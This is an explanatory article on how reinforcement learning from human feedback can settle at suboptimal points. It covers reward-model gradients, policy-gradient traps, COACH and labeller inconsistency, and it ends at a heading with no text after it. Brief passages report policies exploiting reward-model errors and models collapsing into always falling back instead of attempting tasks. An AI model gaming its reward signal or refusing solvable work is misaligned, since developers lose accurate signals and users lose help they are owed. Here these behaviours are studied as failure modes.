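# Learning from Inconsistent and Changing Human Feedback: Why Training Can Settle at a Suboptimal Point

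## How a model learns from human responses, round after round

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a widely used method for turning a language model that only continues text into an assistant whose answers people like. People indicate which of the model's outputs they prefer. Training then adjusts the model to produce more of what they favoured, and the developer presents the adjusted model to people again. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) divide this process into collecting feedback, fitting a model of that feedback and optimising the language model against it, and note that developers repeat these steps in practice.

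If people answer inconsistently, or if this month's respondents want different things from last month's, the training loop can settle on a poor model instead of the best one human judgement can pick out, or it can never settle. The reasons come from how a single round works.

### One round

The language model is a policy, which is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output based on the text a user has typed. Training changes those probabilities. A labeller is anyone whose response is used as a training signal, whether a paid annotator or an ordinary user.

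A round begins when the policy produces two answers to the same request and a labeller picks one. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe how the AI company Anthropic did this in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Workers chatted with a model, saw two possible replies at each turn, chose the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there. The interface also recorded how strong each preference was, but the researchers dropped the weakest preferences and counted all the others equally.

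Labellers cannot judge every output that training requires. Developers therefore train a reward model, a second model that predicts which outputs people favour, and use its score in place of a human verdict. This calls for a rule connecting scores to choices. Almost everyone, according to Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of a course on RLHF, reduces the feedback to pairs of chosen and rejected answers and applies the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a reward r, a single number, and that the chance of a labeller preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

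P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The logistic function σ converts the gap between two answers' rewards into the probability that a labeller prefers the answer with the higher reward. Equal rewards give a probability of one half. A gap of 2.2 gives 1 / (1 + 0.11), or about 0.90, so labellers prefer the better answer about nine times in ten. The odds are exp(2.2), or about 9 to 1, and doubling the gap to 4.4 squares them to about 81 to 1. The model therefore allows for some inconsistency. The same person may pick A today and B tomorrow, and the formula treats this as chance.

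### The gradient for one comparison

Fitting the reward model means finding scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for one comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the labeller's choice. Training reduces this loss by gradient steps, which are small changes to the model's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest.

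Write d for the gap r(A) − r(B) and p = σ(d) for the predicted chance that the labeller picks A. Let y be 1 if the labeller did pick A and 0 if not. The loss is then

L = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p),

and because the slope of σ at d is p(1 − p), its derivative with respect to the gap simplifies to p − y. A gradient step goes against the derivative, so it moves the gap in proportion to y − p. Now let many labellers compare the same two answers, and let a fraction q of them pick A. On average the push on the gap is

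q − p, the observed preference rate minus the predicted rate.

If q = 0.9 and the gap is zero, the model predicts 0.5 and the push is 0.4. At a gap of 1.1, the model predicts 0.75 and the push shrinks to 0.15. At 2.2, the prediction equals q, so the push is zero and the gap stops changing. In general, the gap settles at log(q / (1 − q)). If every labeller picks A, the gap never settles, because the push keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Something else then has to limit the scores, such as a penalty on extreme values or a single pass through the data.

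The point where training settles depends only on how often labellers chose A. If nine in ten labellers prefer a confident falsehood to a correct answer, training settles at a gap of 2.2 in favour of the falsehood. Bai and colleagues saw something similar when their workers often preferred replies containing web addresses that did not work.

A real reward model uses a single set of parameters to score all answers, not just the one pair in this example, so an update for one comparison also shifts other scores. Training stops when the updates from all the comparisons cancel out, which can happen while the score gaps between individual pairs of answers are still wrong.

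### From scores to a new policy

With the reward model in hand, developers turn to the policy. It generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm raises the probability of answers that score well. Unchecked, this would also raise the probability of any answer that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore usually add a reference anchor, a penalty or data mixture that keeps the policy close to a fixed earlier model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard objective as

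maximise: average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference).

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. Under the best policy for this objective, the probability of an answer is exactly proportional to its probability under the reference model multiplied by exp(r/β). Suppose the reference model finds two answers equally likely and the reward gap between them is 2.2. With β = 1 the trained policy favours the better-scoring answer by 9 to 1. With β = 0.5 the ratio is 81 to 1, and with β = 2.2 it is only about 2.7 to 1. A larger β therefore limits how far the policy follows the reward model's errors, but it also limits how far the policy moves where the reward model is right.

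Teams use the penalty in different ways. Bai and colleagues set its weight at 0.001 and suspected it was unnecessary. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues at Meta, 2026) took a social chat model through 15 versions, using a changing reference that averaged initial and intermediate versions. The team also mixed in training data from Llama 3.1, the starting model, to preserve the chat model's general abilities.

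Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, skips the separate reward model. It rearranges the exact solution to express an answer's reward as β times the logarithm of a ratio, the answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model, plus a term that cancels when comparing two answers to the same request. Developers put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and train the policy directly on the recorded choices. The update for each pair is again proportional to the observed rate minus the predicted rate.

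The round ends when the new model is deployed, often after a trial. Nie and colleagues typically gave the new model to a random tenth of users and the current one to another tenth, and compared the two groups over a week.

### Why developers use rounds

If a developer collects every comparison at the outset and trains once, the reward model sees only the old policy's answers. As the policy improves, its answers look less like those, and the reward model has to extrapolate to score them. Bai and colleagues found their reward models less reliable at high scores and attributed this to a shortage of data there. They therefore had workers talk to the newly trained policies, mixed the new comparisons with the existing ones, and trained new reward models and policies on all the data. They did this roughly once a week for about five weeks and gathered 22,000 comparisons. Each time they trained a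 new model instead of continuing with the last, so earlier rounds carried over through the pooled data.

To check whether the gain came only from having more data, Bai and colleagues trained two policies on datasets of equal size. One dataset held about 44,000 comparisons of answers from the initial model. The other held about 15,000 comparisons from each of three sources: the initial model, answers that an early reward model had selected as the best of several, and the weekly rounds. Workers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. This rules out quantity as the explanation, but a change in the labellers could still explain part of the result, because the pool of workers changed during the project and Bai and colleagues expected that its quality had improved.

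A reward model can lose accuracy quickly as new feedback arrives. Nie and colleagues at Meta trained one on data up to late September 2024. It agreed with annotators on 72.5% of test comparisons from the latest batch in that data, but on only 56% to 58% in the next three batches. Where annotators chatted with the model live instead of judging finished conversations, agreement fell from 61% to between 50% and 51%, about the level expected by chance. Adding each new batch to the training data restored much of the accuracy. The team kept its annotation guidelines largely constant, but the drop could reflect changes in the model's answers, the people involved or their requests.

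*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) explains that feedback is collected in large batches because updating a large model is expensive. However, more frequent updates can produce better results. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) compared training once at the end, retraining after every 25,600 choices, and updating after every 64. Both methods with repeated updates did better than training once. The best method, which updated after every 64 choices and also selected the pairs its reward model was most uncertain about, needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the results of training once on 200,000.

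That experiment simulated the labeller with a large reward model whose choices followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly and whose preferences never changed. It therefore tests the algorithm well but doesn't show what happens when people depart from the formula. Even with this simulated labeller, earlier algorithms that updated frequently improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to each reinforcement signal.

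### Who the labellers are

Most published accounts describe paid labellers. Lambert reports in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that professional workforces produce the data for the most popular models. A typical contract runs about six weeks with weekly deliveries, and the buyer and vendor agree beforehand on long instructions that cover priorities and awkward cases. Bai and colleagues gave much less guidance, mostly letting workers decide for themselves what "helpful" meant, and later found that the workers and the company's researchers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons. Early in the project, about 20 people had supplied about 80% of the data.

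Ordinary users have no instructions and respond when they feel like it. Their signals include a thumbs-up, a complaint, and continuing the conversation. Nie and colleagues judged these signals too noisy to be the main reward, even after heavy filtering, and relied mostly on trained annotators. They kept only two of the user signals they tried, a thumbs-up and a further message within ten minutes, and used them to select training examples. The software company Cursor relies far more on user feedback. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe turning users' reactions to its coding model into rewards and releasing a new version as often as every five hours.

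The gradient is almost the same when a model predicts whether a user will give a thumbs-up as when it predicts which answer an annotator will prefer. The push on the model's score is again the observed rate minus the predicted rate. But annotators answer every comparison they are given, whereas the thumbs-up rate depends on both what users thought of the answer and how readily they press buttons. Users who never respond to anything are counted as if they had been unimpressed.

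### What the method assumes about people

Matching the observed rate means learning what people want only if, among other conditions, they share one reward. The formal account in Casper and colleagues assumes a single human whose desires fit a single reward function. Lambert doubts that this holds even for one person, since preferences shift with context and framing and drift during and after labelling. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, instead start from labellers with diverse preferences and observe that current practice averages their answers. When labellers want different things (heterogeneity), the average may suit the larger group, or nobody in particular.

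Their errors must also be independent of one another. If the true rate for a pair is 90%, an estimate from 100 independent choices will typically be off by about 3 percentage points, and one from 10,000 choices by about 0.3. More data reduces the effect of random errors in this way, but not of errors that annotators share. Casper and colleagues give the example of annotators who are asked to select text that satisfies certain constraints, and who may all come to prefer evasive answers. Shared errors shift the observed rate itself, so collecting more labels only makes the estimate of the wrong gap more precise.

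Finally, the population must stay the same from round to round, both in who responds and in how they respond. Under population drift, the resting point moves. Suppose 90% of one month's labellers prefer A, but only 30% of the next month's do. The first group's choices imply a gap of 2.2, and the second group's imply a gap of −0.85. Suppose a developer then pools equal amounts of data from both months, much as Bai and colleagues pooled theirs. Training will settle at a gap of 0.41, which describes neither group, even though no labeller has made a mistake.

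## What it means for training to settle at the wrong point

When training settles on a compromise that suits nobody, the developer sees only a model that has stopped improving and that people do not much like. Several faults produce these same signs, and they need different remedies.

### Four outcomes and how to tell them apart

Suppose users rate answers out of 10 and the model can vary only their length. Short answers get 6, medium ones 4 and long ones 9.

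A model whose short answers are rated 6 may be at a local optimum of the right objective. Slightly longer answers get lower ratings, even though much longer ones would be rated 9. The developer can check by retraining on the same ratings from other starting points. If some runs end at 9, the run that ended at 6 was stuck. If they all end at 6, the result is less conclusive, because they may all have been stuck for the same reason.

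Suppose labellers rate long answers 9 because they look thorough, but would rate them 5 after checking the content. A model that always gives long answers is then optimal for the training objective, but the objective is wrong. Restarting training leads back to the same behaviour, and collecting more ratings from the same labellers only makes the 9 more certain. Training settles elsewhere when someone corrects the labels, for instance by paying people to check a sample of answers properly and training on their ratings.

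The ratings may also depend on which model is in use. Users who get short answers might start asking only quick questions, for which short answers are best. Retraining on their ratings then leaves the model unchanged, so it is a stable point. But a model with longer answers might have drawn harder questions and served people better. Restarting training or correcting labels won't expose this problem, because the short-answer model is the best one for the data it produces. To find it, the developer has to deploy a very different model, give users time to adjust, and compare the two. The later discussion of retraining theory covers the conditions under which such points exist.

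Finally, training may never settle. If users tire of whatever length they have been getting, each round of training reverses the last, and the model alternates between short and long answers. To find the cause, the developer can retrain repeatedly on the same group's responses to the same set of answers, keeping those responses fixed. If the model now settles, changes between rounds caused the swings. If it doesn't, the cause is probably the training procedure, such as steps that are too large, although circular preferences (A over B, B over C, and C over A) can also prevent some methods from settling.

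A system can have more than one of these faults. Restarts require only computing time, so it makes sense to try them before paying for new labels or showing users a different model.

### When a local optimum can exist

Whether ratings of 6, 4 and 9 trap a model depends on what the model can express. Take a model with a single dial θ, which makes the probabilities of short, medium and long answers proportional to exp(−θ), 1 and exp(θ). Turning the dial up favours length, but the model cannot move from mostly short to mostly long answers without giving more medium ones on the way. Its average rating is

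J(θ) = (6 exp(−θ) + 4 + 9 exp(θ)) / (exp(−θ) + 1 + exp(θ)).

The average is 6 when the dial is far down. As the dial turns up, the average falls to a low of 5.76 at θ = −1.30 and then climbs towards 9. At the low point, the model gives 74% short, 20% medium and 5% long answers. If training starts with more than 74% short answers, gradient steps push that share towards 100% and the average towards 6.

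A policy that is free to assign any probabilities behaves differently. It has a separate score for each answer, and the probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores. The gradient of the average reward with respect to the score of answer a is

π(a) × (r(a) − average reward),

where π(a) is the answer's current probability. Long answers have the highest rating, so the bracket is positive for them under any policy that sometimes gives something else. Every exact gradient step therefore raises their score. At the dial's low point, the pushes on short and long answers are both +0.18 and the push on medium answers is −0.36. The dial cannot raise short and long answers together, so the two pushes cancel and it stops. The free policy raises both at the expense of medium answers, and once the average passes 6, the push on short answers turns negative.

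Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues proved in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) that such a free policy reaches the global optimum, even though the average reward is not a single-peaked function of the scores. Mei, Xiao and colleagues showed in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) that the shortfall from the best possible reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps. Both results assume a fixed reward and exact gradients, and under those conditions a free policy has no bad local optimum to get stuck in.

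A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so an update that favours one answer also shifts others. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2025) worked through small cases of this in *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods*. Four answers had rewards of 9, 8, 7 and 6, and the policy described each answer by two numbers instead of giving it its own score. With one set of descriptions, ordinary policy gradient reached a reward of 9. When the researchers swapped the descriptions of the second and third answers, the same method from the same start stopped at 8.

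Both cases can at best fit the true rewards about equally badly, with errors of 14.2 and 14.3, so the difference comes from the order of the answers. Mei and colleagues proved that training reaches the best answer if some setting of the parameters ranks all the answers in the same order as their rewards, provided the descriptions also meet a technical condition. The length dial cannot produce that order, because it always ranks medium between short and long, while the ratings put medium last. Matching the order in this way is sufficient but not necessary, and the proof covers only linear models making a single decision, with neural networks left to future work.

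Their cases also suggest that switching the optimiser on the same data can reveal a local optimum. If the second optimiser produces a clearly better model, the first was stuck. Natural policy gradient, a variant of the ordinary method, reached 9 where the ordinary method stopped at 8, and in a third arrangement the results were reversed.

### Slow stretches and answers the model never tries

Even a free policy can look stuck for a very long time. With two answers, A and B, let p be the probability of A. The average reward changes with the gap between their scores at the rate

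p(1 − p) × (r(A) − r(B)).

At p = 0.5 the factor p(1 − p) is 0.25. At p = 0.01 it is 0.0099, so the gradient is about 25 times weaker, however much better A is. With small steps, raising A's probability to 50% takes about 8 times as long from 1% as from 10%, and about 76 times as long from 0.1% as from 10%. Fitting a reward model does not have this problem. If 90% of labellers prefer A and the model predicts 1%, the gradient towards A is 0.89.

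When a policy chooses among three answers, a good answer can slow the learning of the best one. In their 2020 paper on convergence rates, Mei and colleagues set the rewards at 1, 0.9 and 0.1 and compared two starting policies. Both gave the worst answer 94% of the time. One gave the best answer 5% of the time and the second-best 1%, and it converged quickly. The other had those two shares reversed and did much worse. At first both good answers beat the average reward by a wide margin, so the one the policy gives more often gains probability faster. If that is the second-best answer, the average rises to about 0.9. The best answer then grows slowly, because its update depends on its advantage over the average, now only about 0.1, multiplied by its small probability. The survey *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) notes that in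 tasks with many successive decisions, training can take exponential time or longer to get even moderately close to the optimum.

In practice, developers estimate the gradient from sampled answers, so training cannot directly reinforce an answer that never appears in the sample. If the best answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the model generates 16 answers to a request, the chance of seeing it is about 0.16%. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when answers are either right or wrong, a request with no correct answer in the sample contributes nothing to the gradient under several standard methods. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) shows more generally that the expected gradient for a request is close to zero whenever the reward varies little across the model's answers. Optimisers that rescale the overall gradient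 do not fix this, because such requests still contribute very little compared with others.

Sampling can also turn a temporary slowdown into a permanent failure to reach the best answer. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, showed that ordinary policy gradient still converges to the best answer when each step uses a single sampled answer. Natural policy gradient is much faster with exact gradients, but with single samples it has a positive chance of settling permanently on any of the answers. When all rewards are positive, it raises the score of whichever answer it samples and leaves the other scores unchanged, so an early run of mediocre answers makes further mediocre answers more likely. The researchers proved that any method without outside information about which answer is best either converges no faster than 1/t or has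 some chance of failure. They proposed running several copies and keeping the best, which uses the restart test as a remedy. However, they assumed noiseless rewards, which human labellers do not provide.

These traps also appear in larger models. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to train models to fall back on a safe option when they were likely to fail. They gave a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and an amount c in between for falling back. With c = 0.4, models trained with two standard algorithms on a maze that was always solvable stopped solving it and fell back every time within a few training steps. The researchers varied c for one of the algorithms. At 0.1 the model almost never fell back, at 0.2 it kept some success but soon stopped improving, and at every tested value from 0.3 upwards it collapsed into always falling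 back. Language models trained on mathematics could collapse in the same way. An automatic check supplied these rewards, but human labellers would create the same ordering if they rated cautious non-answers between correct answers and errors.

Arora and colleagues traced the collapse to the shrinking gradient. Once a policy almost always falls back, the gradient is at most proportional to its small probability of doing anything else. They replaced the average reward with a weighted sum of the log probability of success and the log probability of avoiding error. With respect to the logit of p, the slope of log p is 1 − p instead of p(1 − p), so the gradient towards a rare success stays large, provided the sample contains one. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the most cautious setting cut errors from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered the success rate by only 3.1 percentage points compared with rewarding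 success alone.

A flat training curve is therefore poor evidence that a policy has reached an optimum. Bhandari and Russo point out in *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) that a free policy without a penalty never reaches one, and only approaches the best policy as some of its scores grow without limit. A small penalty on near-certain choices gives training a finite stopping point. A reference anchor does something similar but slightly changes the objective.

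### COACH: a convergence proof for a human trainer

Human feedback breaks the assumption of a fixed reward if people respond differently as the learner improves. A trainer may praise a clumsy attempt from a beginner and criticise the same attempt a week later. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) presents COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), an algorithm designed for this situation.

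The learner in COACH makes a series of decisions. Q(s, a) is the total reward it can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then follows its current policy, with later rewards counting for less. V(s) is the average of Q over the actions the policy might take. The difference Q(s, a) − V(s) is the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the learner's usual behaviour. After each action, the trainer gives a number f, and COACH changes the policy's parameters θ by

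Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a),

where α is the step size and ∇π(s, a) is the direction that raises the action's probability fastest. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for the fact that common actions receive more updates.

The proof requires the expected feedback to satisfy

E[f] = Q(s, a) − v(s),

where v(s) can be anything that does not depend on the action. This term is harmless because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1. A bonus given equally to every action pushes all the probabilities up at once, and the pushes cancel on average. What remains is the gradient of the expected reward, so COACH climbs to a local optimum. The proof does not rule out a poor one.

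Feedback equal to the advantage meets the condition and resembles how people train animals. Suppose three actions are worth 4, 6 and 9. While the learner always takes the worst action, the middle one has an advantage of +2, so the trainer praises it. Once the learner always takes the best action, the middle one has an advantage of −3, so the trainer criticizes it. Praise for the best action fades to zero as the learner adopts it, so the trainer can gradually stop responding.

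To test whether people behave like this, MacGlashan and colleagues asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green, an "alright" dog avoided it by a detour, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. Workers scored every step on a slider from −50, labelled as a mild electric shock, to 50, for praise and treats. Each worker saw two episodes of one kind of dog, then a third in which the dog behaved in the "alright" way, whichever kind the worker had seen before. The first step of the third episode was identical for everyone, but its mean score was 9.8 after bad behaviour, −18.3 after alright behaviour and −10.8 after good behaviour.

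People's feedback clearly depended on what the learner had been doing, but the scores fit less well with the proof's premise that feedback is the advantage. Under that premise, an alright step after two alright episodes should have scored close to zero, since it was what the dog usually did, but the workers scored it well below zero. The step should also have scored lowest after good behaviour, where it was a decline. Instead, workers who had seen good behaviour scored it slightly higher than those who had seen alright behaviour, although the difference was not statistically significant.

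The premise allows v(s) to be any standard that applies equally to all actions. A trainer who compared every step with perfect play could therefore mark down the alright dog without breaking the proof. However, that trainer would never have given a positive score to the dog that had been bad, so the workers' standard must have changed with the dog's history. The proof still holds with a changing standard, as long as the standard is the same for every action in a given situation. The experiment cannot show whether it was, because the key measurement in each group concerned only one action. A direct test would need scores for two different actions in the same situation, from people who had seen the same earlier behaviour.

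### What happens when the algorithm misreads the feedback

TAMER, an earlier algorithm, treats each score as a measurement of how good the action is in itself. *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (2021) explains that TAMER treats feedback as the action's value under the best policy, while COACH treats it as the advantage over the current one. MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated the effect of this difference with a small wheeled robot. They taught it with many rapid rewards to stay still when it saw a ball, and then to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both, it correctly stayed still, and the trainer gave it a single reward. Under TAMER the robot then moved forward, because one reward was less than the earlier burst and the algorithm lowered its estimate for staying still. Under COACH any positive score strengthens the action.

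COACH learned all five behaviours that the researchers tried on the robot, each in under two minutes, while TAMER learned only the three simpler ones. However, the trainer was one of the researchers and knew which styles of feedback COACH was built for. The robot also used a modified version of the update rule in the proof.

The proof has a gap concerning delayed rewards. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) show that COACH can converge to a suboptimal policy because it ignores the discount factor γ (a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t). In their five-state example, going right gives a reward of 10 at once, while going left gives 4 and then 10. Going left is worth 4 + 10γ, so it is better only if γ is above 0.6. COACH behaves as if γ were 1, so it always goes left. At γ = 0.2, it gets a discounted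 return of 6 instead of 10. Restarting would not help, because COACH has found the true optimum of the wrong objective.

Shah and colleagues' repaired version, E-COACH, multiplies the feedback at step t by γ to the power t. They prove that it converges under three kinds of feedback (the immediate reward, a simple right-or-wrong signal, and the advantage). For immediate rewards and advantages, the proof guarantees only that it converges to a local optimum or a saddle point, a flat spot that is uphill in some directions. In a simulated 10-by-10 grid, E-COACH did well with all three, while TAMER did poorly with immediate rewards and had difficulty with advantages.

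Shah and colleagues assume that the trainer always follows the chosen feedback rule. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes a method called Advise, which instead treats the trainer as correct only with a certain probability. Advise outperformed other methods on artificial feedback, and researchers later validated it with human trainers.

For advantage feedback, Shah and colleagues accept the original argument that COACH converges. Nota and Thomas (2019) give a reason to doubt it in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, which studies updates that discount future rewards when valuing an action but give late steps as much weight as early ones. COACH makes the same kind of update when its trainer's scores equal the discounted advantage. Nota and Thomas prove that such an update need not be the gradient of any function, so there may be no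 objective that it maximizes. In one of their examples, exact updates drive the policy towards a total reward of −99 when the opposite choice would earn 99, and the policy is also the worst possible if future rewards are discounted. Leaving out the discount on late steps is common, and only one of eight papers behind widely used algorithms acknowledged it. The omission makes no difference when an episode has a single step, so a chat model that treats each whole answer as one action avoids the problem.

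Guarantees for learning from comparisons are similarly limited. Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Provable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with an Unknown Link Function*, drop the Bradley-Terry formula and assume only that people are more likely to prefer the option with the higher reward. Their algorithm changes the policy slightly in a random direction, asks people to compare batches of behaviour from before and after the change, and follows the majority. It provably approaches a point where the gradient is small, which could be a poor local optimum or one of the slow stretches described above. Two errors also remain however long training runs. The first comes from the limited number of comparisons per step and shrinks with the fourth root of that number, so halving the error takes 16 times as many comparisons. The second arises because people cannot reliably tell apart two policies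 of nearly equal quality, and it shrinks only if they judge larger batches.

### Reward models that have gone out of date

Ordinary RLHF trains the policy to raise a reward model's score, so the policy it settles on can be no better than that score. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that a reward model fitted to old outputs can prevent training from reaching the best policy, even with unlimited data. Suppose satisfaction rises with length up to 300 words and then falls, the old model wrote between 50 and 200 words, and the reward model can only fit a straight line. More comparisons of old answers make the estimate of the line's slope more precise, but the line still rises past 300 words, where satisfaction falls.

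The argument depends on the reward model being too simple to represent human preferences exactly. Training then finds the best compromise for the answers in the training data, which is the wrong compromise for the answers the policy gives later. A perfectly flexible reward model with unlimited data covering every possible answer would avoid the problem, but no real one comes close. The result of the developer's test of adding data therefore depends on which answers are compared. More comparisons of the old model's answers leave the error in place, but comparisons of the current model's answers can remove it.

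New comparisons are expensive to collect, so Ackermann and colleagues reuse old ones. They retrain the reward model after each stage of policy training and give more weight to comparisons between answers that the current policy is likely to produce. On a summarisation task with a large reward model in place of human judges, this raised the share of summaries that beat a human-written reference from 62.9% with standard training to 73.6%. When a small commercial language model labelled the comparisons and judged the summaries, the share rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

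It is less clear that the reweighting produced these gains, because the method also moves the reference anchor to the latest policy after each stage. In a single-run comparison, moving the anchor while keeping the old reward model raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. To keep the weights stable, Ackermann and colleagues also raised each to the power 0.001, so even a millionfold difference in probability gives a weight of only about 1.014. The headline figures are therefore less direct support for the theoretical diagnosis than they appear. The researchers themselves say that corrected reward models do not guarantee the best policy.

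Many recent methods update the reward model and the policy together. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) reviews several of them and notes that a fixed reward model makes the mismatch worse and encourages policies to exploit its errors. Asghari and colleagues, who needed far fewer choices when they updated frequently, also tried dropping the reward model and updating the policy directly. This worked somewhat better than training once but was not competitive with updating both. But when both are updated, the policy determines the data on which the reward model trains, and the reward model determines how the policy changes next, as *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) describes. Because the reward is no longer fixed, the guarantee that a free policy reaches the global optimum no longer applies to the whole loop.

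## Labellers who make mistakes

Labellers sometimes record a choice they would reject if they thought carefully. How much this harms the model depends on how often they do it and, even more, on whether their mistakes are biased in the same direction.

### How often people contradict themselves and each other

The most direct way to measure labellers' consistency is to give them the same comparison twice. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one written with access to personal details about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time, compared with 50% expected from random choices. Agreement was 73.9% when the first verdict was "much better" and 58.6% when it was "slightly better",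 although with so few comparisons this difference could be due to chance.

Suppose each person has a fixed view of each pair but reports it wrongly with probability e. If the same person judges a pair twice, the two verdicts match when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability (1 − e)² + e², or 0.68 when e = 0.2. But the probability would also be 0.68 if the person made no mistakes and sincerely chose one option 80% of the time and the other 20%, as the Bradley-Terry model allows. So we can measure inconsistency by repeating a question, but we can't tell from this how much of it is error.

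Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for repeats in existing data. In PRISM, a dataset of scores for chatbot answers, they found 683 cases in which one person had scored two nearly identical exchanges. In 19.9% of them, the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people score how harmful a request is, the scores for 35.7% of similar pairs differed by at least 15 points. That figure overstates the inconsistency because some of the paired requests differed in harmfulness. Among the pairs the researchers judged equivalent, 29.2% had scores more than 15 points apart.

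Different people agree with each other little more often than one person agrees with their own earlier judgments. In *PADMÉ* (2026), three annotators were unanimous on 51% of 150 pairs. They would be unanimous on 25% if they chose by coin toss, and on 52% (0.8³ + 0.2³) if they shared one view and each independently made mistakes 20% of the time. Differences in what the annotators want would also lower unanimity.

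The form of the question also matters. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings from 1 to 7 for individual answers and, separately, direct choices between the same answers. The order implied by the ratings matched the direct choice in only 40.6% of 500 comparisons. In most of the mismatches, one method gave a tie and the other gave a winner. The two methods gave opposite winners in 14.2% of all comparisons, or about a third of those in which both gave a winner. Some of these may be disagreements between people, because the ratings and choices were annotated independently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five annotators judging image aesthetics agreed somewhat more in their direct choices than in the choices implied by their ratings (a kappa of 0.373 against 0.306, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

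Asking people to explain their choices does not reliably expose mistakes. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between AI answers and then justify their choices. In 200 cases, the justification page secretly showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They failed to notice 91% of the time, and many praised details found only in the rejected answer. This suggests that people would seldom catch a mistake on review, though it doesn't measure how often they make one.

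### When mistakes are random

Suppose a fraction p of labellers would prefer answer A on reflection, and every labeller records the opposite of their real preference with probability e. A label for A then comes either from someone who prefers A and records it correctly or from someone who prefers B and slips:

observed rate = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = (1 − 2e)p + e.

With p = 0.9 and e = 0.2, the observed rate is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.74. The reward gap settles at log(0.74 / 0.26), or 1.05, instead of the 2.20 it would reach without errors. A still gets the higher reward. This is true for any e below 0.5, because the errors multiply p − 0.5 by 1 − 2e, which is positive, so the observed rate stays above 0.5.

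The mistakes slow learning, however. When the reward gap is zero, they reduce the push on it from 0.40 to 0.24. The policy's gradient shrinks along with the reward gap, eventually by about half. A policy without a reference anchor still moves towards always giving A. With an anchor of β = 1 and two answers that are equally likely under the reference model, the policy ends up giving A 74% of the time instead of 90%.

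Lowering β to 0.48 would restore the 90% for this pair but would not correct other pairs, because errors shrink large gaps more than small ones. At e = 0.2, a true gap of 0.41 shrinks to 0.24, while a gap of 4.60 shrinks to 1.35. The shrunken gap cannot exceed log(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39, however large the true gap is.

This compression can change which policy is best. Suppose a model has one bluntness setting for all requests. On nine requests in ten, 60% of labellers would prefer the blunt answer, and on the tenth, 99% would prefer the gentle one. The true gaps of 0.41 and −4.60 have a weighted average of −0.09, so the gentle setting is better. With 20% random errors, the learned gaps are 0.24 and −1.35. Both still have the right sign, but their weighted average is +0.08, so training makes the model blunt.

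Wu measured the compression by randomly reversing labels in Anthropic's published comparisons and training reward models on them. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers halved when 16% of labels were reversed for a small model and 33% for a larger one. The formula above predicts that every gap halves by the time 25% of labels are reversed, so something it omits, such as training that stops before the gaps settle, must partly explain the larger model's result.

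Accuracy is a poor warning sign because it depends only on which answer scores higher. With 10% of labels reversed, it fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Wu also used the corrupted reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers. With half the labels reversed, the picks scored no better than random answers on the uncorrupted model. Yet the corrupted model's own scores kept rising as the number of answers grew, so a developer watching those scores would have thought the picks were improving.

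### When mistakes point the same way

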